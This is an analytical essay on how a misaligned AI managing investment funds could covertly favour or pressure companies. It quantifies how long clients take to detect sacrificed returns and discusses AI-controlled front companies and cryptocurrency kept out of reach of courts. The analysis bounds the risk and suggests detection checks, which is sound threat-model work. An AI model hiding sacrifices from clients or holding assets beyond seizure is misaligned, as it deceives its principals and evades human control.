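A benchmark affects what managers buy even when they are nowhere near a limit. In Pavlova and Sikorskaya's model, a manager's pay depends partly on the fund's return, with weight a, and partly on its return relative to the benchmark, with weight b. (These are pay weights, unlike the a and b above.) The manager's best portfolio has two parts. One reflects the manager's view of each stock's risk and return. The other is a fixed holding of

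b ÷ (a + b) × benchmark weight

in each benchmark stock, whatever the manager thinks of the company. The fraction is 0 for a manager paid only on the fund's own return and close to 1 for one paid almost entirely on relative return. By comparing real portfolios with their benchmarks, Pavlova and Sikorskaya put it at roughly 0.57 for a typical active fund, though this is a correlation and other things may affect it.

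They then measure how much of this fixed demand each company attracts. For every benchmark that includes the company, they multiply the money that follows the benchmark by the company's weight in it. They add up the results, divide the total by the company's market value, and call the ratio benchmarking intensity.

The paper tested whether managers behave this way by looking at companies near the line between two American indexes, the Russell 1000 for larger companies and the Russell 2000 for smaller ones. Companies just above and below the line are much alike, but different funds follow them. When a company moved up out of the Russell 2000, index funds that tracked that index sold 0.84% of the company's shares. Active funds with the same benchmark, which were free to keep the stock, sold 0.55%. Active funds benchmarked to an index of medium-sized companies, which the company had just joined,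 bought 0.39%. Funds with higher tracking error reacted less.

This steady demand can also affect what companies build. Kashyap, Kovrijnykh and colleagues (2021), in *The benchmark inclusion subsidy*, start from the fact that investors usually pay less for a company's shares when it takes on a risky project. Managers who hold a fixed amount of the stock don't react to the added risk, so the price falls less if the company is in the benchmark. The same project is then worth more to that company than to an identical one outside, by

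k · λ · b/(a + b) · (σ_y² + ρ · σ · σ_y)

Here k is the market's aversion to risk, λ is the size of the fund industry, σ_y is the volatility of the project's cash flows, σ is the volatility of the company's existing cash flows, and ρ is the correlation between the two sets of cash flows. Risky projects that resemble the company's existing business get the largest subsidy.

With figures for the S&P 500, the model implies that being in the benchmark lowers a company's cost of capital by 0.94 percentage points. This estimate is rough. It falls to 0.60 with the broader Russell 1000, and ranges from 0 to 2.6 under different assumptions about who owns the shares. Five empirical studies reviewed by Kashyap's group are consistent with this effect. In one, 222 companies that joined the S&P 500 issued more shares and invested more than similar companies that didn't. But it is hard to rule out that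 they did so because they were already growing, since growing companies often join an index.

Benchmarks therefore probably change corporate decisions, but this gives a single allocator little influence. The subsidy comes from thousands of funds that would hold the stock anyway, and a company keeps it for as long as it stays in the index. An AI that helped decide which companies belong in an index would have more influence, since it could redirect money it didn't manage. Mandates that fix how much a fund holds in shares may also make share prices more sensitive to money flowing in and out. Ruf and Sun analyse this effect in *Mandate Models and the Inelastic Market Hypothesis*.

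### Slack, and how long it takes to notice

Suppose an AI can beat its benchmark by 3 percentage points a year and its clients expect only 1. It can spend up to 2 points a year on another aim without clients being able to tell from its returns. For a $100 billion fund, this slack is $2 billion a year.

Favouring a company may use up little of the allocator's slack. Buying a fairly priced share gives up no return on average, whatever the reason for buying it. If the company's shares lag the benchmark by 10 percentage points a year, a bet of 6.7% of the fund lowers the fund's annual return by only 0.67 points. With shares, an allocator will usually reach its tracking-error limit before it runs out of slack. Slack matters more for loans on generous terms, because the allocator gives up return on every dollar it lends.

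Clients who suspected a sacrifice would have to tell it apart from bad luck. Over T years, a fund's average return relative to its benchmark has a random error of about TE ÷ √T, where TE is the tracking error. A sacrifice of s points a year reaches two standard errors, a common threshold for evidence, after

T = (2 · TE ÷ s)² years

| Tracking error | 0.5 points given up | 1 point given up | 2 points given up |
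|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16 years | 4 years | 1 year |
| 2% | 64 years | 16 years | 4 years |
| 4% | 256 years | 64 years | 16 years |

At a tracking error of 4%, clients with 16 years of returns would have only about an even chance of detecting that an allocator had sacrificed 2 percentage points of return a year. An 80% chance would require roughly twice as many years.

The table also overstates clients' ability to detect a shortfall, because it assumes they know the AI should have earned 3 points. Clients who expect 1 and get 1 see no shortfall, however long they wait. If the AI invested honestly at first and started sacrificing returns later, clients could compare the two periods, but with a 4% tracking error each period would have to last 32 years.

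A client could detect sacrificed returns much sooner by having a different AI run a simulated portfolio under the same mandate. If the two portfolios were so similar that the gap between their annual returns had a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, a sacrifice of 2 points a year would show after about a year. A copy of the same model wouldn't help, since it might make the same sacrifice. The client can also check the holdings for a large bet on one company, which is easy to see, though the AI may have a plausible reason for it.

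### Would a better investor have more slack?

In principle, an AI that was much better at investing than people would have far more room to stray than any human manager. If it could beat its benchmark by 10 percentage points a year when clients expected 1, it could give up most of that gain and still exceed their expectations. Clients might also give it more money and looser limits. Until they did, though, its skill would not let it hold a larger stake in any company, because position and tracking-error limits don't depend on returns.

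How much return the AI could give up without losing clients would also depend on its rivals. If it could deliver 10 points of excess return after fees and another AI manager offered 9, clients would come to expect about 9, and the first AI could give up only 1 before they had a reason to move. Managers with similar skill would undercut each other's fees, so more of the return would go to clients. They would also buy the same underpriced shares, which would raise the prices and shrink the excess return.

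So far there is little sign of large excess returns that an allocator could give up. The EU funds that ESMA identified as using AI did no better than others. Norway's fund beat its benchmark by 0.15 percentage points in 2016, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Management of the Government Pension Fund in 2016* (2017). On $100 billion, that margin would be $150 million.

Competition may work slowly, because clients who need 16 years to spot a 2-point sacrifice will need about as long to spot a manager who is 2 points better. It would hardly work at all if rival managers used the same model and made the same sacrifice.

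A misaligned AI's slack per dollar should still shrink as AI systems manage more of the world's money. All investors together earn the market's return, so before fees one group can beat it only if the rest fall behind. If AI systems managed 1% of all shares and beat the market by 3 percentage points a year, everyone else would fall behind by about 0.03 points. If they managed half, everyone else would fall behind by 3 points a year, and many would switch to index funds, making the AI systems' lead hard to sustain.

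## What withdrawals and margin calls do to an allocator that loses money

Most limits in a mandate are percentages of the fund, so a fund that shrinks can hold less of every company. Bad investments shrink a fund directly. They also prompt clients to withdraw money and lenders to ask for repayment, which may force the fund to sell the shares that gave it influence.

### How withdrawals multiply a loss

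Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny give a simple rule for this in *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997). A specialist manager runs a fund of size F, invests an amount D in an asset that looks too cheap, and keeps the rest in cash. Clients don't understand the strategy well enough to judge it, so they go by results. If the asset's price moves from p₁ to p₂, the fund's size in the next period is

F₂ = F − a · D · (1 − p₂/p₁)

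Here *a* measures how sensitive clients are to losses. If *a* is 1, they withdraw nothing and the fund shrinks only by what it lost. If *a* is 2, they withdraw a dollar for every dollar the fund loses.

Take a fund of $100 million with $80 million in one company's shares, and suppose the price falls by 20%. With a = 2, the fund shrinks to

100 − 2 · 80 · 0.2 = $68 million

Half the $32 million drop is the investment loss and half is withdrawals. The fund can pay the $16 million of withdrawals from its $20 million of cash, so it keeps all its shares and all its votes. If the price then falls another 20%, the shares lose $12.8 million and clients ask for $12.8 million more. Only $4 million of cash is left, so the manager has to sell $8.8 million of shares, or 17% of the holding. In total, the share price has fallen 36% and the fund has shrunk by almost 58%.

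The damage is worse for a fund that owns a large part of a company. In Shleifer and Vishny's model, when a fund with no spare cash has a dollar less to invest, the company's market value falls by a dollar. Suppose the fund owns a fraction h of the company, and other investors' pessimism lowers the company's value by $1. The fund then has a · h dollars less to invest, which lowers the value again, and so on. The total fall is

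1 + ah + (ah)² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − ah)

With a = 2, a $1 fall becomes a $1.25 fall if the fund owns 10% of the company, and a $1.67 fall if it owns 20%. The holdings that would give an allocator the most influence are therefore also the most dangerous to keep through a bad year. A manager who foresees this keeps cash in reserve and buys less, even when the asset is cheap. A misaligned AI that wanted to keep its stake in a favoured company would also have to hold cash and start with a smaller stake.

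### How clients respond in practice

Clients of ordinary share funds are slower to leave than a = 2 implies. Erik Sirri and Peter Tufano's *Costly Search and Mutual Fund Flows* (1998) found that money poured into the best-performing American share funds between 1971 and 1990 but left the worst ones much more slowly. Judith Chevalier and Glenn Ellison's *Risk Taking by Mutual Funds as a Response to Incentives* (1997) found that clients react more strongly to the results of young funds than of old ones, presumably because a long record makes one bad year less informative. An AI manager with a short record would therefore face less patient clients.

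Corporate bond funds show the opposite pattern. *Investor Flows and Fragility in Corporate Bond Funds* (Itay Goldstein, Hao Jiang and David Ng, 2017) found that withdrawals after bad results were stronger than inflows after good ones, especially when the funds' bonds were hard to sell. Clients who leave such a fund early get a price that doesn't yet reflect the cost of selling bonds to repay them. Those who stay pay that cost, so each client has a reason to leave before the others.

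Pension schemes and other institutions also dismiss managers after poor results. Amit Goyal and Sunil Wahal examined the decisions of about 3,400 American institutions in *The Selection and Termination of Investment Management Firms by Plan Sponsors* (2008), and found that those that replaced a manager would have done about as well by keeping the old one. Institutions therefore dismiss unlucky managers as well as bad ones. The threat of dismissal would constrain a misaligned AI after a run of losses, whatever their cause, but would do little to constrain one that misbehaved while making money.

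### Borrowing makes the fall faster

Suppose a fund has $25 million of its own money, called equity, and borrows $75 million. It can then buy $100 million of shares and cast four times as many votes as it could with its equity alone. But the debt stays the same when prices fall, so a 25% fall wipes out the equity. In general, a fund with assets of L times its equity loses all its equity after a fall of 1/L.

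Lenders act well before that point. After a 10% fall, the shares are worth $90 million and the equity is $15 million, so assets are six times equity. If the lenders insist on going back to four times, the fund can hold only $60 million of shares, so it has to sell $30 million, a third of what it has left. A fund that hadn't borrowed could have kept all its shares through the same fall.

Margin calls also leave less time to raise cash than withdrawals do. A hedge fund's clients usually have to give weeks or months of notice before they withdraw money, while a lender may demand cash within a day. If the borrower doesn't pay, the lender can sell the collateral.

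### Situational Awareness

The hedge fund Situational Awareness went through this in July 2026. People ran the fund, so it is evidence about borrowing and concentrated bets rather than about AI managers. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who had never managed money, launched it in July 2024 with a reported $225 million (Son, 2026, *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund*). It bought shares in companies that supply AI data centres, such as the memory-chip maker SK Hynix and the cloud company CoreWeave, and shorted software companies, selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less.

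Accounts of the fund's peak size differ. *Citadel Buys Situational Awareness’s Stock Portfolio After Big Losses in AI* (Zuckerman, Rudegeair and Gardizy, 2026) puts it at well over $20 billion after about two years, while Son gives $45 billion. The fund had about $10 billion left after losing 67% in July, which implies roughly $30 billion at the start of the month if little money came in or went out. The $45 billion may include shares bought with borrowed money. If so, the roughly $35 billion loss reported in The Free Press' *How to Lose 35 Billion* is too high.

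The amount of borrowing is just as uncertain. Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Bank of America were among the fund's lenders, and some banks offered to lend it four to five times its capital, according to NDTV's *He Was Called The "Nostradamus" Of AI, Then His Fund Lost Billions*, a syndicated agency story. Barclays turned the fund away because so much of its money was in one sector. The Wall Street Journal reported that the fund had borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of capital, according to Roytburg (2026), *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*. With that much debt across the whole fund, a fall of 20–25% would have wiped it out. The fund survived a fall of about 30% in its main stocks, losing a little over twice that percentage, probably because the borrowing applied only to its listed shares. About a third of its holdings were stakes in private companies, which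 have no daily market price.

AI stocks fell sharply in July as investors worried about the cost of data centres. According to Roytburg, rival traders worked out what the fund owned and sold those shares short, betting that it would have to sell. Banks demanded more collateral, the fund sold shares to provide it, and the sales pushed prices down further. Aschenbrenner compared this to a bank run. The fund tried to sell $3.5 billion of its stake in Anthropic, but the deal fell through. After overnight negotiations, Ken Griffin's investment firm Citadel bought most of the fund's listed shares on 30 July at more than 10% below the market price.

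The Financial Times put the sale at about $16 billion, according to *AI“神童”折戟华尔街* (李), so the discount cost the fund at least $1.6 billion. Citadel could wait for a better price, and it had already sold 80% of the portfolio by late August (Knab, 2026, *Citadel sold 80% of Situational Awareness portfolio gathering huge profits*). Citadel made a similar purchase in 2006, when it took over the energy portfolio of the failing hedge fund Amaranth (Blockworks, *Friday Charts*).

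The fund repaid its lenders and kept its private holdings, including about $5 billion of Anthropic. Semafor's *High-flying hedge fund sells holdings to Citadel after AI losses* compares the episode to the 2021 collapse of Archegos, an investment firm that had also borrowed heavily to buy a few stocks. Archegos's slower lenders lost money.

Lenders caused the sale, not clients. Many clients had agreed to lock up their money for years, according to PYMNTS's *Ex-OpenAI Prodigy Turns $1.5B Hedge Fund Into AI Bet*. Shleifer and Vishny's rule would have predicted withdrawals, but some investors tried to put new money in within days of the losses, Bloomberg reported, as relayed in Hedgeweek's *Silicon Valley investors still backing Aschenbrenner despite hedge fund turmoil*. The lenders had the same effect as withdrawals would have had, and the lock-up agreed with clients gave no protection against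 them.

Long-standing clients also had less to complain about than the July figure suggests. The fund had gained 439% in the first half of the year and lost 65% in the third quarter, so a dollar invested in January was worth

5.39 × 0.35 ≈ $1.89

at the end of September. That matches the 88.5% gain for the year that the fund reported to investors. A dollar invested at the end of June was worth 35 cents.

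The fund was trading again within a week. By 6 August it had made a $400 million investment, according to *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value* (Stanciuc, 2026). *SEC subpoenas Wall Street banks over Situational Awareness* (Parmar, Doherty and White, 2026) reported that later that month the SEC, the American markets regulator, subpoenaed the fund's banks about its trading. JPMorgan withdrew its lending. In November Aschenbrenner was talking to other banks about borrowing again and considering raising money in 2027, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*. In a letter dated 24 November, the fund told investors that it wasn't taking new money for now but might borrow again at lower levels, according to *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026).

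A company facing demands from this fund could have waited, because shareholders usually elect directors once a year and the fund lost most of its listed shares overnight. The fund's size also made it a target. Investors studied its quarterly filings for ideas about what to buy, and the same kind of information helps traders who want to force a sale. A misaligned AI that borrowed to build large stakes would give other traders the same opportunity, whether or not they knew it was misaligned.

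The private holdings survived better. Banks are unlikely to lend against shares that don't trade, as Blockworks points out, so lenders had little claim on them. This protection can end when a company lists, because banks readily lend against listed shares. After Anthropic's initial public offering, about 70% of the fund's portfolio was in listed shares, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*. Keeping a stake also doesn't guarantee influence, since Anthropic's voting structure limits what its shareholders can decide.

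Could a better investor have borrowed as much safely? Cliff Asness, who runs the investment firm AQR, told The Free Press that the lesson was never to "go full Kelly". The Kelly rule gives the bet size that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. For a portfolio with volatility σ and an expected return of μ above the cost of borrowing, the rule is roughly

assets ÷ equity = μ ÷ σ²

If volatility is 40% a year, holding shares worth four times equity is right only when μ is 64% a year. An investor who expects 64% and should have expected 32% holds twice the best amount, and the portfolio then grows no faster than cash in the long run. Holding the same shares without borrowing would beat cash by about 24 percentage points a year. Even a very good AI investor would have to estimate μ from uncertain evidence, so if it wanted lasting influence, it would have reason to borrow much less than the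 rule allows. That would also limit how many shares it could control.

### Money that cannot leave quickly

Some allocators manage money that clients can't withdraw at short notice. This protects the pool of money, but the allocator could still lose control of it.

| Kind of money | When it can leave | Who can replace the allocator |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary open-ended fund | Usually any business day | The fund's board or management company |
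| Hedge fund with a lock-up | After the lock-up ends, with notice | The firm that runs the fund |
| Closed-end fund | Clients can only sell their shares in the fund to someone else | The fund's board and shareholders |
| Insurer's assets | As claims fall due or customers cancel policies | The insurer's managers |
| University endowment | A few percent a year, to pay for spending | The trustees |
| Sovereign wealth fund | When the government draws on it | The government |

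A closed-end fund raises money once and then lists its shares on an exchange. Unhappy clients sell those shares to other investors, so the fund doesn't have to sell anything. But if the share price falls well below the value of what the fund owns, an activist can buy shares cheaply and demand changes. In November 2026 Saba Capital, an investor known for this, was set to replace Baillie Gifford as manager of Edinburgh Worldwide, a British closed-end fund, Hedgeweek reported. Baillie Gifford would lose control of the money even though it stayed in the fund.

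Insurers collect premiums years before they pay many of the claims, and life insurance customers often pay a penalty to cancel early. This makes insurers attractive to investment firms such as Apollo, which gained a large pool of money to invest when it merged with the life insurer Athene in 2022. But regulators set how much capital an insurer must hold against each kind of asset, which makes concentrated bets on shares expensive.

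Endowments and sovereign funds can wait out losses the longest. Norway's fund has no outside clients who could withdraw their money, and it borrows little, so it can keep holding the same shares after a bad year. Its managers still answer to the finance ministry, which cut their tracking-error limit after the financial crisis.

A lock-up doesn't stop any of these institutions from replacing an AI that works for it. A hedge fund's clients may be unable to withdraw their money for three years, but its staff could replace the AI in an afternoon. How long the AI keeps control depends on whether the staff notice a problem and want to act on it while returns are good. A long lock-up also removes one outside check, because clients who grow suspicious can't move their money.

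### Assets that an AI owns or controls

An AI with capital of its own would have no clients to satisfy. It could get that capital by trading for itself, charging for its work or stealing. Stealing a client's money by diverting it into the AI's own account would be much easier to prove than using the leeway the client allows to favour one company.

The law generally treats AI systems as property, so they can't own property. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that rule out legal personhood for AI. A company is a legal person, however, and can own shares, lend money and sue. Shawn Bayern argued in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2015) that American law may let software control a company that has no human owner. A founder sets up a limited liability company, signs an agreement binding the company to follow the software's decisions,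 and then leaves the company. Many states dissolve such a company if it has had no members for 90 days. Bayern suggests ways around this, such as two companies that own each other, but a court could reject the arrangement.

Lynn LoPucki argues in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that states and countries compete for the fees companies pay to register, so at least one of them might tolerate companies run by software. An AI may not need such a place, because it could pay or trick a person to get them to own an ordinary company and follow the AI's instructions. The owner could take the money or go to the police, but until then the company would look like any other.

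Most of the assets an AI controlled would depend on institutions that obey courts. Listed shares are normally entries in the records of a broker or custodian (a firm that holds securities for others), and deposits are entries in a bank's records. A judge can order these firms to freeze an account even if nobody has found the computers the AI runs on. Banks also have to check who is behind a company before they open an account for it, though a human front may pass that check.

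Cryptocurrency is harder to freeze. Whoever has a wallet's private key, a secret number, can move its contents. Tether and Circle, which issue the largest digital tokens tied to the dollar, can block tokens at a particular address. Nobody can do that with bitcoin, so the authorities need the key to seize it. In 2022 American investigators seized about 94,000 bitcoin, then worth $3.6 billion, that had been stolen from the exchange Bitfinex, after they found the keys in an online storage account. An AI would also have to store its keys somewhere, but it could keep copies in several countries.

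The law can also have gaps. In 2024 an American appeals court ruled that the Treasury could not impose sanctions on certain programs of Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. The court held that the programs were not anyone's property, because they run on a blockchain and nobody can change or stop them.

The assets that are hardest to seize are also the least useful for influencing companies. Owning bitcoin gives an AI no votes in any company. To buy a listed company's shares, the AI would normally need a broker, and a court could then seize the shares. It could lend cryptocurrency directly to a company desperate for funds, but if the company didn't repay, the AI would need a court to enforce the loan and would have to appear there through a legal person.

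Kulveit replied to Davidson that property rights hold only while a state enforces them, and this applies to AI owners too. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. Nobody disputed that Russia owned the money, and the bank had no clients who could withdraw it, but the institutions holding it obeyed their own governments. A company acting as a front for an AI would have far less protection than a state.

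Governments would have to connect the company to the AI and then be willing to act. They might hesitate if the company employed thousands of people or ran services that hospitals depended on. They would also need someone to carry out an order to freeze its assets. If copies of the same AI kept the accounts at the bank and the custodian, the freeze would work only with their compliance or with human staff who could still do the job without them.

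## Buying and selling shares as a way to influence companies

An allocator that has kept its clients and lenders can buy one company's shares and sell another's. These are secondary-market trades, so neither company receives or loses any cash. The trades can still influence a company, but only if they move its share price, the new price changes the return investors require, and managers change their plans as a result. Selling shares to influence a company is called exit, while voting and pressing managers directly is called voice.

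### From the share price to a new factory

Suppose a company can build a plant for $1 billion that will earn $82 million a year indefinitely. If its investors require a return of 8% a year, the plant is worth $82 million ÷ 0.08 = $1.025 billion, and the company should build it. If they require 8.4%, the plant is worth only $976 million, and the company should not build it. This required return is the company's cost of capital. A lower share price means a higher cost of capital, since new buyers get the same future profits for less money.

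In *The Impact of Impact Investing*, Berk and van Binsbergen (2025) study this route for divestment, in which investors sell shares in companies they consider harmful. They also consider whether selling could change a company by changing who votes. They expect this to work against the sellers' aims, because the buyers probably care less about the harm than the sellers did. A misaligned AI would have the same problem, since selling shares in a company it wants to change would give the AI's votes to investors who don't share its aim.

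### How much extra return the other investors require

When some investors refuse to hold a company's shares, the rest have to hold more of them, and they want a higher return for doing so. A simple model gives the size of the increase.

Let a fraction φ of all capital shun a group of companies that make up a fraction w of the market. Before the boycott, every investor has a fraction w of their money in these companies. Afterwards, investors with only 1 − φ of the capital hold all the targets' shares, so the fraction of their money in the targets rises by

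w ÷ (1 − φ) − w = w · φ/(1 − φ)

In the standard model of investor behaviour, the extra return they require is this increase, times the variance of the risk it adds, times their risk aversion γ. If the targets' shares have volatility σ, their variance is σ². But investors can offset part of the risk by selling other shares that move with the targets, and the boycotters will buy those. If ρ is the correlation between the two groups of shares, this removes a fraction ρ² of the variance. What remains gives

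extra return = γ · φ/(1 − φ) · w · σ² · (1 − ρ²)

Berk and van Binsbergen reach the same result and apply it to American data. Berk and van Binsbergen take γσ² to be 6%, the usual estimate of the extra return on shares over safe assets. The targets are companies that one index of American shares includes but its socially responsible version leaves out. They make up 27% of the market, and their correlation with the other shares is 0.93. Socially responsible funds hold about 2% of mutual fund money. The extra return is then

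6% · (0.02 ÷ 0.98) · 27% · (1 − 0.93²) ≈ 0.0045%

They report it as 0.44 basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. On the $1 billion plant, that adds about $45,000 a year to the profit investors require. With the same inputs, larger boycotts have these effects:

| Share of capital that shuns the targets | Extra return required (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0045 |
| 20% | 0.05 |
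| 33% | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.22 |
| 80% | 0.88 |
| 90% | 1.97 |

Berk and van Binsbergen conclude that a boycott would need over 80% of the market to have a significant effect. A large part of the reason is that the targets' shares are highly correlated with the rest of the market. If they moved independently, every figure in the table would be about seven times larger.

Does it help to aim at a single company? Its shares are harder to replace with others, but they are also a tiny part of everyone's portfolio. Take a $200 billion company in a $60 trillion market, and suppose the part of its volatility that has nothing to do with other shares is 30% a year. Berk and van Binsbergen's figures imply a γ of about 2.7. If half of all capital shuns the company, the extra return is

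2.7 · 1 · 0.33% · 30%² ≈ 0.08%

On this model, boycotting one company has even less effect than boycotting a quarter of the market, because the other investors need to add so little of that company's stock to their portfolios.

Berk and van Binsbergen also looked for the effect in share prices. Joining the socially responsible index raised a company's price by 0.24%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. This is weak evidence, because the largest fund that follows the index had about $12 billion in 2021 and so owned roughly 0.03% of each company in it. Even if prices were very sensitive to trading, the effect of purchases that small would be hard to detect.

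### How far trades move prices

The model assumes that investors readily hold more of a company's stock when its expected return rises slightly. Research on the price multiplier, the rise in market value caused by one dollar of net buying, suggests that many investors don't.

Gabaix and Koijen (2021), in *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations*, studied times when large institutions bought or sold for reasons of their own. They estimate that moving $1 from bonds into shares raises the value of the whole stock market by about $5, with a range of $3 to $8. Mandates help to explain why. Suppose funds own all the shares and must keep 80% of their money in them. New money arrives, and they want to buy $1 more of shares. Nobody will sell, so the price rises until the shares are worth $1 more. That makes the funds richer by $1, so their mandates now call for another 80 cents of shares,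 which raises the price again. The total is

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = $5

Few investors can counteract this, because a fund that holds only shares can't swap them for bonds, and hedge funds own less than 5% of the market and tend to sell in bad times.

An allocator with a particular company in mind cares about the multiplier for one share, which is lower because investors can switch between similar companies. Bouchaud (2022), in *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis*, puts it at about 1. The immediate effect of a trade is much larger. For a purchase of size Q, when investors trade a total of V in a day and the daily volatility is σ, the price of an American share moves by roughly

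0.5 · σ · √(Q ÷ V)

Suppose investors trade $1 billion a day of the $200 billion company's shares, and the share price has a daily volatility of 2.5%. Buying $10 million of shares then raises the price by 0.125%, which adds $250 million to the company's value, or $25 for every dollar spent. Most of this increase soon fades, leaving about $1 for every dollar spent. Only the lasting increase should matter to managers planning a factory.

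Other estimates are roughly similar. Chaudhry's (2026) review of this research gives a typical multiplier of 2 for a single company's shares. *Estimating Investor Demand Elasticity with Endogenous Firm Responses* (Wang, 2025) finds that investors cut their holdings by 1.7% when the price rises by 1%, which implies a multiplier of about 0.6. Wang also estimates that about 29% of the initial price rise reflects real improvement in the company, because companies sell new shares when their price is high and put the money to use.

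A multiplier of 1 or 2 sounds far more promising for an allocator than Berk and van Binsbergen's result, but a large move in the price is a small move in the cost of capital. For a company whose dividends grow steadily,

required return = dividend ÷ price + growth rate

If a share's dividend yield is 4% and its price falls permanently by 5%, the yield becomes 4% ÷ 0.95 = 4.21%, so the required return rises by about 0.2 percentage points. At a yield of 1.5%, which is closer to that of large American companies, the required return would rise by only 0.08 percentage points.

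The two approaches still disagree about the size of the effect. Suppose again that investors with 2% of capital boycott a quarter of the market, and so sell 2% of each target's shares. Gabaix and Koijen cite evidence that the multiplier for broad groups of shares, such as those of small companies, is close to 5, so the table covers multipliers up to 5. It assumes a 4% dividend yield.

| Assumption | Lasting fall in price | Rise in required return (percentage points) |
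|---|---|---|
| Berk and van Binsbergen's formula | 0.1% | 0.0045 |
| Multiplier of 1 | 2% | 0.08 |
| Multiplier of 2 | 4% | 0.17 |
| Multiplier of 5 | 10% | 0.44 |

Much of this hundredfold range depends on how many investors respond to prices. If a further fraction n of capital ignores prices, as index funds do, the term φ/(1 − φ) in the formula becomes φ/(1 − φ − n), because fewer investors are left to take the unwanted shares. The formula then matches a multiplier of 1 if only about 5% of capital responds to prices. That percentage seems too low, but real investors are certainly less free to respond than those in the model.

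### Lasting trades and hidden motives

How much a purchase moves prices also depends on how long the allocator plans to hold its position. Van Binsbergen, David and Opp (2026), in *How (Not) to Identify Demand Elasticities in Dynamic Asset Markets*, argue that high multipliers don't show that investors respond weakly to expected returns. Suppose a central bank credibly promises to keep a share's price 1% higher for a year. Investors who buy at the higher price can also sell at the higher price, so they have no reason to sell today, but they will sell in large amounts when the support is about to end. In their model, a lasting purchase of shares across the whole market can have a multiplier of 2 or more even when investors respond strongly to expected returns.

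Chaudhry compares this to a grocery shop that cuts the price of cereal by 10%. Customers stock up if the cut lasts a day, but buy only a little more if it is permanent. In a version of Gabaix and Koijen's model that Chaudhry uses, the multiplier is

1 ÷ (ζ + κ · s)

where s is the speed at which the trade will be reversed, ζ is how strongly investors respond to a permanent price change, and κ is how strongly they respond to a temporary one. Since κ is much larger than ζ, an allocator moves the price most if other investors expect it to hold its position for years. A fund that clients can empty in a month is poorly placed to do this.

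A credible announcement of future purchases can therefore raise a price before the purchases are made. A central bank can make such an announcement, but a misaligned AI would find it harder because it would have to tell the market its plan and give its clients an ordinary reason for it.

Secrecy can also increase the effect of a trade. *Expectations and Inelastic Markets* (Bastianello, 2026) considers investors who treat a higher price as evidence that shares are worth more. If prices rose by 1%, investors who ignored this evidence would cut their holdings of the whole market by about 25%, while those who took the new price as their forecast of future prices would cut them by only 1.8%. Traders who don't know why an AI is selling may likewise suspect that it has bad news about the company, and sell too. They would probably buy again once the company's profits turned out to be normal.

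Economists haven't settled how to interpret the estimates. *Demand Elasticity in Dynamic Asset Pricing*, for example, argues that trades also change how risky a share is, so standard methods underestimate how strongly investors respond to prices. In its model, these methods capture only about 40% of the true response. For an allocator, the multiplier for lasting trades is more useful because it measures how far the price moves, whatever the reason.

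The $100 billion fund described earlier, which has a 2% limit on tracking error, could buy about $6.7 billion of the $200 billion company's shares, or 3.3% of them. With a multiplier between 1 and 2 and a dividend yield of 4%, the purchase would lower the company's required return by 0.13 to 0.25 percentage points for as long as the fund keeps the shares. To punish the company, the fund could sell only the $330 million of shares it already holds, which would raise the required return by about 0.01 percentage points.

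### Competing capital

A multiplier already accounts for investors who buy what the allocator sells, but other investors may also change how they trade over time. If an AI keeps a share underpriced, other funds have more reason to study the company and buy aggressively when the price falls.

Haddad, Huebner and Loualiche (2025), in *How Competitive Is the Stock Market?*, measured this reaction among American institutions. When one group of investors stops responding to prices, the others respond more strongly, but this offsets only two-thirds of the change. The growth of index funds over 20 years has therefore made demand for individual shares about 11% less responsive to price.

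Haddad and colleagues describe each investor's responsiveness as a personal level E₀, minus χ times the market's average responsiveness, E. If a fraction a of the capital belongs to investors who respond to prices, the average has to satisfy

E = a · (E₀ − χ · E), so E = a · E₀ ÷ (1 + a · χ)

A small percentage fall in a then lowers E by 1/(1 + a · χ) times that percentage. With no reaction (χ = 0), the market loses all the responsiveness of the investors who left, while with a very strong reaction it loses almost none. An offset of two-thirds means a · χ is about 2.

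Suppose AI systems with a shared aim take over a tenth of the price-sensitive money in a company's shares and stop paying attention to the price. If other investors didn't react, demand for the shares would become 10% less responsive to price. With the reaction that Haddad's group found, demand becomes about 3% less responsive, and later trades move the price about 3% further than before. Competition therefore offsets most of the fall in responsiveness, but not the effect of the AI systems' own trades.

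Competing investors don't fully correct mispriced shares because studying a company costs money, mandates restrict what they can buy, and a cheap share can get cheaper while their own clients are withdrawing money. They could correct much less of the mispricing if they used the same AI model. The formula for a boycott treats everyone outside the boycott as a willing buyer, so φ has to include every fund whose model shares the aim, even if the funds have different managers.

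The company itself can also take the other side of a trade, by issuing new shares if they become too expensive or buying some back if they become too cheap. Gabaix and Koijen tentatively estimate that spending $1 on buybacks instead of dividends adds about $2 to the value of the stock market.

### What managers do when the price changes

Managers usually approve a project if they expect it to earn more than a minimum return, called the hurdle rate. In textbooks, the hurdle rate moves one-for-one with the cost of capital. *Firms' Discount Rates and Investment* (Gormsen and Huber, 2025) tested this using about 7,000 figures that 3,000 companies mentioned on calls with analysts. On average, companies changed their hurdle rates by only 0.25 percentage points for each 1-point change in their cost of capital. They hardly adjusted them within two years, but adjusted them much more over periods longer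 than five years.

Managers were aware of the changes. Over one to two years, about 65% of companies revised their estimate of their cost of capital, but only about 15% revised their hurdle rate. Many companies seem to prefer to keep the hurdle rate stable. Hurdle rates are also about 3 percentage points above the cost of capital on average, so a small rise in the cost of capital leaves most approved projects comfortably profitable.

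A lasting 5% fall in the share price, which raises the required return by 0.2 percentage points, would therefore raise the average hurdle rate by about 0.05 points, for example from 12% to 12.05%. Very few projects have expected returns between those two numbers, and managers can't forecast returns that precisely. An AI might have to hold the price down for years to get even this effect.

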